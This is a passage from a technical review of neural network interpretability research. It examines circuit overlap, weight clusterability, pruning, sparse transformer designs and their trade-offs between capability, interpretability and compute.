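But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits hadn't changed. In a separate analysis, which scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off, the overlap between heads was 0.006, about what chance would give. The overlap between groups of connections, rather than heads, was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

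These results remove the evidence for a shared circuit, but they don't show that the models use different algorithms. Two networks can perform the same step with different heads, because a head's number is arbitrary. In the example Sheng and Fu examined, both models followed a similar path through attention and feedforward layers but used different components. A better comparison would match components by what they do.

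Overlap between repeated extractions on one model also needs to be compared with a random baseline. Two runs on the same model gave groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 overlap between random selections of the same size in the sparse model.

Some parts of the extracted circuits did have specific effects. Some tasks combined several simpler proof rules, and their circuits included nodes that weren't in the circuits for the simpler tasks. Ablating these extra nodes in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher, which makes this test more informative than an ordinary necessity test because it shows that the ablation didn't just damage the model in general.

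Circuit size was more stable than the choice of components. Sheng and Fu ranked three training methods by the size of the circuits they produced, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. A stable ranking doesn't mean that the search found the same circuit each time, or a faithful one. For one type of circuit, the ranking did change when they lowered the permitted loss from 0.08 to 0.04, so comparing the methods at only one loss could have made a different method look best.

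## Do modular weights mean separate functions?

If a network consisted of parts with separate functions, people could study one part at a time instead of extracting a new circuit for every task. One way to look for such parts is to check whether the weights divide the network into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures this using only the weights, so it avoids the choices of prompt and ablation that make circuit sizes hard to compare. But the measure only describes how the network is connected, and the evidence that each group also has its own function is fairly weak.

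### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph in which each unit is a point, and an edge joins two units in adjacent layers if the weight between them isn't zero. The edge's strength is the absolute value of that weight. In a convolutional network, the points are channels, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute weights in the filter that connects two channels.

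To score a division of the units into groups, they calculate what fraction of each group's connections leave it, then add up the fractions:

normalized cut = Σ (weight leaving the group) / (total weight attached to the group's units)

Suppose the edges inside each of two groups have a total weight of 8, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 2. Each group's total counts its internal edges twice, because both ends are in the group, and the edges between the groups once. Each total is therefore 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, and the normalized cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22. A lower cut means a cleaner split. If edges between the groups made up half of each total, the cut would be 1.

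There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to place strongly connected units close together, then groups nearby units. The main experiments used 12 groups. If weight were spread evenly, 11/12 of each group's weight would leave it, so the cut would be about 11.

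A low cut can also come from sparsity alone, because a graph with few edges is easier to split. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the network's cut with those of the shuffled copies. In one set of small networks trained to classify digits, weight pruning lowered the average cut from 10.02 to 7.11. The average for the shuffled copies fell almost as much, from 10.04 to 7.43, so nearly 90% of the apparent gain in modularity came from having fewer weights.

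### Trained networks and random ones

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to classify small pictures of digits or clothes. Before training, the cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Training lowered them in almost every setting, and most of the networks had lower cuts than all or nearly all of their shuffled copies. The exceptions were mainly networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, including VGG and ResNet models, consistently had lower cuts than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

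The results for smaller convolutional networks were less consistent. Pruning did not make the smallest ones more clusterable than their shuffled copies. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies only with both dropout and pruning.

The researchers suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits side by side in each picture. In one version the digits were always the same, so recognising either was enough. In the other, the network had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum, which requires recognising both. Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their cuts were not lower in absolute terms, so the result only weakly supports the idea.

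They also tried to make networks more clusterable by adding a term to the training loss that penalises certain eigenvalues of the matrix spectral clustering uses. Small eigenvalues mean the graph is easy to split. The table gives averages over ten small networks in each condition.

| Training | Pruned | Cut | Cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
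| Ordinary | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Rewarded for clusterability | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Rewarded for clusterability | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the reward made networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, with little loss of accuracy. The averages only partly support this. Without pruning, the rewarded networks had lower cuts than ordinary ones, but their shuffled copies had lower cuts still. The reward seems to have changed the sizes of the weights so that any arrangement of them is easier to split. With pruning, the rewarded networks had lower cuts than their shuffled copies, but they were 3.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary pruned networks.

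A method that needed less computation was to start training from clustered weights. The researchers randomly assigned each hidden unit to one of ten groups, then multiplied the starting weights within groups by 4.6 and those between groups by 0.6, which keeps the average weight size the same. Fully connected networks trained from these weights were more clusterable and no less accurate. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

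### What the clusters do

Filan and colleagues hoped that clusters would be meaningful parts. Several of the same researchers later tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer. They reasoned that if a piece has its own function, removing it should harm the network (importance), and its units should respond to related things (coherence).

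The researchers measured a piece's importance by zeroing its weights and recording the drop in accuracy. More pieces were unusually important than expected by chance, but the typical piece often wasn't. Pieces found by clustering the whole network's weights had an average importance of 1.21 in a VGG trained on ImageNet and 0.68 in a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where 1 means as important as random groups. The clustering therefore found some important pieces even in the CIFAR-10 network, where the average piece mattered less than a random group.

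Whether the pieces appeared coherent depended on the test. For each piece, the researchers generated an image to activate all of its units as strongly as possible. Pieces generally responded more strongly to their images than random groups of units did to theirs, so the units within a piece seem to respond to related inputs. The difference was usually small, between 1.04 and 1.08 on the same scale in the ImageNet VGG.

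Tests almost never found a connection between a cluster and particular classes. Removing a cluster tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing random units. A cluster may still have a function, since one that detects fur would help to recognise many animals. But nobody could use these clusters to isolate the part of the network that recognises, say, dogs. Hod and colleagues also acknowledge that importance and coherence may not reliably indicate something a person could understand, and that their tests don't identify what a cluster does.

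### How separate do the parts have to be?

Nobody knows what the right parts of an ordinary network are, so it is hard to tell whether clustering has found them. Béna and Goodman (2021) avoided this problem in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* by designing a network with known parts. It had two sub-networks of 100 units each, and each sub-network received a picture of one digit. The whole network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. Each sub-network could therefore specialise in its own digit, as long as it passed on whether that digit was odd or even.

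Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the sub-networks from one in each direction to all 10,000. They measured the separation of the wiring by Q, the share of connections that lie inside the groups minus the share that would lie there if the wiring were random. In the earlier example with weights of 8, 8 and 2, 16 of the 18 are inside a group, and random wiring would put half of them there, so Q is 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39. The highest possible value for two equal groups is 0.5. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that exist, then

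Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

They measured specialisation in three ways. The first was how accurately a retrained output layer could identify each digit from a sub-network's activity after it passed through a five-unit bottleneck. The second was where in the network the weights most useful for recognising a digit were located. The third was how similar a sub-network's activity remained across inputs that shared its own digit, compared with inputs that shared the other digit.

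The first and third measures started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks existed. The second rose more gradually, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4, where 11% of those connections existed. At a Q of 0.35, the sub-networks showed little or no specialisation. The example with weights of 8, 8 and 2 has a Q of 0.39, which is below the level at which any of the three measures rose substantially, even though the network looks cleanly divided.

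The exact thresholds may not apply to other networks. The sub-networks needed to exchange only one bit of information, which Béna and Goodman suggest could explain why they had to be almost disconnected before they specialised. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that moderately modular wiring isn't good evidence of separate functions.

### Training for modules

More recent work has trained networks to be modular and then tested what the modules do. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) studied small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, that learned by trial and error to move around a grid. They gave each unit a position in a plane and penalised weights on longer connections more heavily. They occasionally swapped the positions of units when this reduced the penalty. After training, they removed the smallest weights.

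The networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. To test this, the researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In another, which controlled movement in three dimensions, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

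In the tasks with moving obstacles, networks with a disabled module succeeded less often overall, but the share of their moves that ended in failure didn't increase. This suggests the remaining modules still worked properly, and it is better evidence of separate functions than a low cut. But some of the effect on movement may be automatic, since strongly negative weights leading to the "up" and "down" outputs would suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module did. Moving around a grid also divides more neatly than most tasks, because it has separate axes.

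At the point where modules appeared, the average reward had also fallen, by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in a task where the network had to reach the correct key.

Soligo and colleagues present their modules as a way to make networks easier to interpret. They measured how isolated the modules were and how well they matched groups of units with correlated activity. They did not measure how well people understood the modules, and they suggest user studies as future work. Their closest thing to a practical test used the video game Pong, where a diagram of the sparse network showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position, a flaw other researchers had already found by other means.

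Golechha and colleagues trained convolutional networks for clusterability in 2025. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that those networks had smaller circuits for each class, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes. If so, simpler circuits and specialised clusters don't have to appear together.

### Pruned vision transformers

Weight pruning is an easier way to get modular weights because it starts from a trained model. Zhang built an evaluation called IMPACT to test whether pruning also simplifies the computation. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights using Wanda, a method that removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then briefly trained the remaining weights to recover accuracy.

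Zhang measured the modularity gap of the feedforward layers, which is the average normalized cut of shuffled copies of the weights minus that of the real weights. The gap was 0.27 for the original model, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after removing 90%. By this measure, pruning made the weights up to nearly four times as modular.

Most of the increase came from which weights were missing. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90%. Very small clusters may also have contributed, because the normalized cut weights all clusters equally. Clusters containing less than 1% of a layer's nodes made up 20% of the clusters in the original model and about 40% in the pruned ones. In a more extreme case, Filan and colleagues found that tiny disconnected groups gave some networks a cut near zero. They retrained those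 networks because the score didn't reflect the rest of the network.

**A control for the extra training.** A pruned model has lost weights, but it has also had more training than the original. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy the same additional training. This control mattered a great deal for measures of single units. One of them was how well the most important units for a class distinguish it from other classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The original model scored 0.853, the unpruned control scored 0.773, and the model with 70% of its weights removed scored 0.791. The extra training lowered the score, and pruning reversed some of that loss. Without the control, pruning would have appeared to make units less specific.

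That small benefit from pruning did not appear in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, where pruning made units less specific. An earlier unit count, covered in the section "Do units that match labelled concepts rank vision models correctly?", also showed no gain from pruning. The modularity gap stayed at 0.27 after the extra training, so the increase in that measure must come from pruning.

Zhang next looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether a picture belongs to a given class. The 74,160 candidate nodes included feedforward units, coordinates of the vectors that each layer reads and writes, and the queries, keys and values of whole attention heads. Like Gao and colleagues' search, Zhang's used masks and mean ablation, but Zhang changed the method in several ways to make the comparison fairer.

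The first change was to train the circuits to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. A circuit trained on the correct labels can learn rules that the model doesn't use. Zhang showed this with a nonsense task like Drori's, in which circuits had to predict a class from pictures of an unrelated one. Circuits with 19% of the original model's nodes reached 93% accuracy.

The second change limits the LayerNorm amplification described in the previous section. In the ablated model, Zhang's LayerNorm clamp divides by either the value LayerNorm would normally divide by or the value it divides by in the full model on the same picture, whichever is larger. The few remaining nodes therefore can't make up for the missing ones. Zhang also tried always dividing by the value from the full model, which is closer to Drori's method, but some searches then failed completely because mean ablation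 sometimes makes a vector much larger than usual.

The clamp affected which model seemed to have smaller circuits. In a check on 20 classes without the clamp, the circuits of one version with 90% of its weights removed appeared 2.3 percentage points smaller than the original model's. With the clamp, they appeared 0.3 points larger. Both differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The third change was to compare circuits at matched fidelity. Zhang measured fidelity by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

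κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a heavily pruned model assigns only 10 of 100 test pictures to a class. A circuit that never predicts the class agrees with the model on 90% of the pictures, but chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Plain agreement would make a very small circuit look sufficient for such a model. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ reached by any model's circuit as the target and trimmed the other circuits until they only just reached it. The target κ averaged 0.69.

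### No smaller and no more separate

Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes. The table gives averages for the original model and the two versions that recovered by training on labels. The shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, % of all nodes | Shared core divided by circuit size | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
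|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0 | 0.177 | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8 | 0.184 | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8 | 0.197 | 24.9% |

The pruned models had slightly larger circuits, as did two versions that recovered by imitating the original model instead of training on labels. In a separate comparison at a higher fidelity, the unpruned control's circuits were 0.24 percentage points larger than the original's, and those of the model with 70% of its weights removed were another 0.58 points larger. The extra training therefore accounts for only part of the increase.

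The shared core is a more direct test of whether functions are separate. It made up about the same fraction of a circuit after pruning removed 70% of the weights, and a slightly larger fraction after pruning removed 90%. If pruning had divided the network into parts for different classes, this fraction would have fallen. Circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, overlapped more than those for unrelated classes, and pruning did not change this difference.

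The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Pruned models are fragile under any kind of ablation. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. A search may therefore have to keep extra nodes just to keep a pruned model working. When Zhang used activations from other pictures instead of averages, one model with 70% of its weights removed still had larger circuits, but one with 90% removed no longer clearly differed from the original. The margins of error also cover only the choice of classes, not variation between training runs.

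All of these circuits are too large to read. Fifteen percent of the nodes is about 11,000, and the differences between models are a few hundred. Circuit sizes also depend heavily on the search. In a check on 20 classes, doubling the penalty on nodes roughly halved them. But no version of the comparison showed a clear reduction for the pruned models.

### Restoring the missing weights

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what a class depends on. This time, Zhang removed 70% of the weights without recovery training, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the missing weights between nodes in that class's original circuit, and compared this with restoring the same number between nodes in other classes' circuits or between random nodes.

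For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit. Over all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, which Zhang measured by the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. The alternatives undid at most 42%. Because some of the restored weights might have been more important in general, Zhang also matched the weights inside and outside the circuit by layer and by their Wanda score. Restoring the weights inside then undid 94% of the damage, while restoring those outside undid only 8%.

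This is useful evidence because it comes from repairing a damaged model rather than ablating everything outside a circuit, so it avoids many of the problems described in the previous section. But Zhang tested only circuits from the original models, so the experiment doesn't show that the circuits found in pruned models are equally good. The size comparison depends on both sets of circuits.

### Why sparse training gave smaller circuits

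These results don't conflict with the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues reported (see "Does a smaller circuit mean a more interpretable model?"). One reason is that Gao and colleagues counted edges, whereas Zhang mainly counted nodes. The pruned circuits were also much smaller when counted in weights, by a factor of about 3 after removing 70% of the weights and about 9 after removing 90%.

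That reduction comes almost entirely from the pruning itself. The original model's circuits contain 22.8% of its weights. If 10% of the weights remain and a circuit contains 24.9% of those, it has 2.49% of the original number, about a ninth of 22.8%. Pruning removed weights throughout the network without reducing the circuits' share of those that remained.

Differences in counting can't explain everything, though, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models. The other important difference is that Gao and colleagues' and Drori's models lost weights during training, while Zhang's lost them afterwards. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes connections from an existing computation. Yan and colleagues did get smaller circuits from a model that had already been trained, but their sparse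 factors create new units, while pruning keeps the original ones.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differ in model type, tasks and degree of sparsity. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept one weight in 1,000, while Zhang's kept at least one in ten. Drori's smaller circuits came from a search that let LayerNorm amplify the remaining nodes, which Zhang found can favour sparse models. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would help separate the effect of sparse training from these other differences.

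## What must be held equal, and what does the gain cost?

Zhang could separate the effect of pruning from that of extra training because an unpruned copy of the model received the same extra training. Researchers who train a new architecture from scratch have more to match, and they can't match everything at once because the altered model may need extra units to reach the same loss.

The table lists the usual choices. Inference means running the trained model.

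| What researchers match | Question the comparison answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Is the altered model easier to understand than an equally good one? | Width, number of weights, training text, compute |
| Width | What does the change do to a layer of the same size? | Loss |
| Number of weights | Which design makes better use of the same memory? | Loss, compute per token |
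| Training compute | What does a developer get for a fixed budget? | Number of weights, time on real hardware |
| Inference cost | What does a user get for the same cost per token? | Loss, training cost |

The measured gain in interpretability can depend on whether models are compared at equal width or equal loss. CRATE mostly had higher explanation scores than GPT-2 at equal width, but its lead was less than half as large in the earlier estimate at equal loss.

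### One sparse model against two baselines

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared one altered model with two baselines, each matched to it in a different way. They trained 35 five-layer language models on TinyStories, short children's stories written by GPT-4. In the sparse models, each feedforward layer applies ReLU and then TopK, which keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The main sparse model has 8,192 units per layer, with 8 active on each token.

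One dense baseline has the same loss as the sparse model but only 1,024 units per layer. The other has the same width as the sparse model, and therefore nearly the same number of weights, but a lower loss. Each network's detection score is based on 100 random units, and guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91.

| Baseline | Score (95% interval) | Sparse model's gain | Relative gain | Ratio of scores above chance |
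|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same loss | 0.605 (0.55 to 0.65) | 0.261 | 43% | 3.5 |
| Same width | 0.667 (0.61 to 0.72) | 0.199 | 30% | 2.2 |

The comparison at equal loss measures the effect of the whole design, including the extra width, and shows that the sparse model's higher score doesn't come from predicting text less well. The comparison at equal width isolates the effect of TopK. Widening the dense model raised its score by 0.062, and adding TopK to the wide model raised it by another 0.199, so TopK seems to account for about three quarters of the total gain. But TopK's effect could differ in a narrow layer, and these scores don't include a narrow model with TopK.

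Both gains are much larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.07 for each when the intervals are combined. The 0.062 from width alone is within that margin, so it could be chance. However, all 35 models started from the same random seed, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The models are also small, and Korznikov and colleagues say the models' units specialise in simple things such as syntax, characters' states and story conventions.

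Neither comparison matches how often units are active. The average unit in the sparse model is active on about 0.1% of tokens, while an ordinary ReLU unit can be weakly active on many more. Counting only the most active units in the two dense models, as Paulo and colleagues did with ordinary units, would show how much of the gain comes from training with TopK and how much from removing weak activations.

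The sparse model needs eight times as many units as the dense model with the same loss. Only 8 units are active, but the layer must calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest. With a residual stream of 256 coordinates, that takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token, while the narrow dense layer needs about 0.5 million in total. The sparse layer therefore uses about four times as much computation, even if it skips every inactive unit when it writes its output. A dense model that used the same computation per token would have about 4,096 units per layer and a lower loss.

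Another experiment suggests that the narrower model loses some of the separation between features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers, with an error of about 8%. By their measure, about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of a typical dense unit's activity. One dense unit combined four unrelated sparse units, which respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Superposition would predict this, although a layer that learns by imitation may differ from one that learns from text.

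They also tested whether an SAE could recover the sparse layer's units, since success would make redesigning the network less necessary. For each unit, they found the SAE feature whose direction was most similar to the unit's output direction. The average similarity was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder and roughly 0.24 for random directions. The SAE did poorly even though its dictionary had the right number of features and the right number active at a time.

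### Effective model size

A difference in loss is hard to judge by itself, so Elhage and colleagues converted it into a difference in model size. They used the baseline models to estimate how loss falls as the number of weights grows. An altered model's effective size is the size at which a baseline model would have the same loss. For example, if baseline models with 1 and 2 billion weights have losses of 2.3 and 2.1, a SoLU model with 1 billion weights and a loss of 2.1 has an effective size of 2 billion weights.

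SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller, and the effect was greater in larger models. At a 50% penalty, such a model would need at least 100 billion weights to match an ordinary model with 50 billion.

With the extra LayerNorm, the SoLU models' effective size was between 0.95 and 1.05 times their actual size at every scale, and 1.01 times for the largest model. Elhage and colleagues think these differences are probably noise. Training was less than 1% slower. The models performed similarly overall on seven other tests, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so these results may slightly understate its performance.

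SoLU therefore reduced performance very little, but perhaps partly because the LayerNorm let superposition back in through small activations, as Elhage and colleagues suspect. That small loss is less impressive if the network kept much of the superposition the design was meant to remove.

Effective size also shows how closely researchers need to match losses. Korznikov and colleagues fitted this formula to their models, where M is the number of feedforward units divided by the width of the residual stream:

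loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Under this formula, reducing the loss by 1% takes about 30% more width. Two models whose losses match "within 1%" can therefore differ substantially in size.

They also use the formula to argue that sparsity requires little extra width, because going from 64 active units to 8 takes a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. But that figure compares two sparse models, and they needed eight times the width to match a dense model. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect on loss of going from 64 active units to 8, so the factor of 2.3 is only a rough guide.

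### The capability-interpretability frontier

Comparing two models at the same loss gives only one point on a trade-off. Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against average circuit size for many weight-sparse models. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.20 and circuits of 200 edges, B has 1.25 and 80, and C has 1.27 and 150. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B has a lower loss and smaller circuits.

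If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks a model's circuits but raises its loss, which moves the model along the frontier between the two. Widening the model shifts the frontier itself. When Gao and colleagues widened models but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both loss and circuit size fell. Each unit in the wider model has fewer connections, and the nonzero weights can go in more places. Making activations sparser improved the trade-off up to a point, then worsened it.

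A new method that gives smaller circuits at a higher loss may be no improvement, since removing more weights does the same. It is an improvement only if it reaches a combination of loss and circuit size that the existing method can't.

This plot leaves out compute. Widening a model takes more compute even when the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, because training still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it will set to zero. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in both training and inference, than dense models of similar capability. The roughly 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing models with equal loss. At equal compute, the dense model would predict text much better, and the comparison doesn't show how large its circuits would then be.

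Much of the extra computing time comes from hardware limits. The fastest circuits in a graphics chip multiply large, regular blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered through a matrix. The chip's general-purpose circuits can skip them, but on Nvidia's H100 they are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found them worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Some chips can exploit a regular pattern with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed. Better software could narrow the speed gap, but the researchers argue that it can't eliminate the gap.

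Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping models interpretable. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights in total. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They suggest building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, or using sparse models to study a dense model's behaviour on narrow tasks such as deception.

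### Two attempts to lower the cost

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse code inside the network. Before each feedforward layer, a bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. The feedforward layer receives only the vector reconstructed from those features, whereas an SAE added after training might find features that the network doesn't use. Attention has no such bottleneck, though, and the feedforward units can still be polysemantic.

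A learned dictionary at every layer would take a lot of memory, so the bottleneck calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number. Every coordinate has the same magnitude, and it is positive if certain binary digits of that number contain an even count of ones and negative if the count is odd. Feature 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first two digits is positive and one that depends on the last two is negative. The researchers chose the digits so that any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a similarity of at most about 0.04 in their larger model. To find the active features quickly, the bottleneck scores a first group of features and then only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones.

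Mack and colleagues matched loss to within 1% by training the dense baseline on less text. At 1.3 billion weights, the parity model needed 20 billion tokens and the dense model 3 billion, a ratio of 6.7. The parity model also took 1.22 times as long per token, so its training took about 8 times as long overall. For a smaller pair with about 200 million weights, the same calculation gives about 14. Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger scale, but the upper figure fits the smaller models better.

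Stopping the baseline early can bias the comparison, because training can change interpretability as well as loss. For instance, a half-trained CRATE had lower explanation scores than the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by training a baseline with fewer units on the same text, but their two models then differed in width.

The parity model's advantage depended on the measure. The comparison was with two kinds of SAE trained on the dense baseline:

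- **Probing**, which tests how well a few features identify a concept: 0.802 for the parity model, and 0.786 and 0.769 for the SAEs.
- **Explanation score:** 0.796 for the parity model, and 0.859 and 0.891 for the SAEs.
- **Absorption**, in which a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over part of its role: almost none in the parity model, and more in both SAEs.

Changing the model's answer also took fewer edits with the parity features than with SAE features on all three tasks tested. Someone might therefore prefer the parity features for controlling the model and an SAE for readable descriptions.

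Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, instead matched training compute. The design replaces each feedforward layer with a very large pool of linear units and a gating network that selects a few for each token. If unit i has gate value gᵢ, input weights uᵢ and output weights vᵢ, the layer's output for an input z is

Σ gᵢ vᵢ (uᵢ · z), summed over the selected units

Once the gating network has selected units, the rest of the layer is linear, so it is easier to analyse. Selection also takes little compute, because each unit corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each of two short lists. A million units need two lists of 1,000 scores, whereas the layers in the Sparse Transformer must calculate every unit's activation.

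Schug compared five kinds of feedforward layer at four training budgets, trying several model sizes for each so that every design could use a suitable one. The abstract says the new layer improved prediction across budgets, while the main text makes the more cautious claim that it is competitive. The comparison held the number of arithmetic operations equal, but not training time, and Schug acknowledges that current hardware is better suited to dense calculations. The sparse models also tend to have more weights to store.

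The evidence on interpretability comes from a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Tokens with similar roles, such as characters' names, tended to select similar groups of units. Replacing the gate values in a sentence like "The turtle was slow" with those from a sentence about another noun moved the model's prediction moderately towards that noun's adjective. These results suggest that the selected groups have meaning, but Schug did not score a dense model in the same way. The experiments therefore don't measure how much interpretability the design adds, though they do support a claim about efficiency in models with up to 4 billion weights.

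### Why a single ratio doesn't work

The gains and costs in the table have so little in common that dividing each gain by its cost would not show which design offers the best trade-off.

| Design | Gain over the baseline | What researchers matched | Reported or implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | About 60% of units pass a quick human rating, up from 35%, except in the largest model | Width and approximate loss | Under 1% slower training |
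| Sparse Transformer | Explanation score of 0.866, up from 0.605 | Loss | 8 times as many feedforward units |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits about 16 times smaller | Loss | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Parity bottleneck | Better probing and a worse explanation score than SAEs | Loss, within 1% | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Sparsely gated linear units | No baseline for interpretability | Training operations | More weights to store |

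A single result can give several ratios, depending on how the gain is measured. Compared with the baseline at the same loss, the Sparse Transformer's accuracy is 1.4 times as high, its score above chance is 3.5 times as high, and its error rate is 2.9 times lower. Dividing these gains by the eightfold increase in units gives 0.18, 0.44 and 0.37. For weight-sparse models, dividing a 16-fold gain by the increase in compute gives between 0.016 and 0.16. The Sparse Transformer's ratios are higher, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because one divides by units and the other by compute.

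The measures also have different limits. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.605 can improve by a factor of at most 1.65. Reductions in circuit size have no such limit, and a 16-fold reduction is possible because the dense circuits are so large. The ratio of gain to loss isn't meaningful for SoLU's largest model. Its effective size was 1.01 times its actual size, a slight increase instead of a loss, and its gain in human ratings was too small to distinguish from zero.

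It would be more useful to train several designs on the same text with the same compute, and plot loss against the same measure of interpretability for each. Gao and colleagues did part of this when they plotted a frontier for weight-sparse models, but they did not hold compute equal.

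## Does the changed model help people debug, edit or audit it?

A developer who adopts a more interpretable architecture presumably wants to use it for tasks such as finding faults before release or correcting them afterwards. The most direct test is to give people, or an automated tool, a task whose answer the researchers know, and compare how well they do with the altered model and with an ordinary one. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this application-grounded evaluation, or human-grounded if the task is simplified.

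The altered model and its baseline are harder to match here than in comparisons of circuit size, because their faults have to match too. If the altered model makes cruder mistakes, people will find more of them without understanding the model any better.

### A sparse final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, changed only the last layer of a classifier. This layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features below it. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every class uses all 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues refitted the layer with a penalty on its weights β:

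λ × [α Σ|β| + ½(1 − α) Σβ²]

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The sum of absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero because its pull on a weight doesn't weaken as the weight shrinks. Wong and colleagues then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Test accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, and each class used only a few dozen features.

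Keeping the ordinary layer and looking only at its largest weights gives a poor account of its decisions. When both layers were restricted to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 58.5% for the ordinary layer but only to 69.8% for the sparse one.

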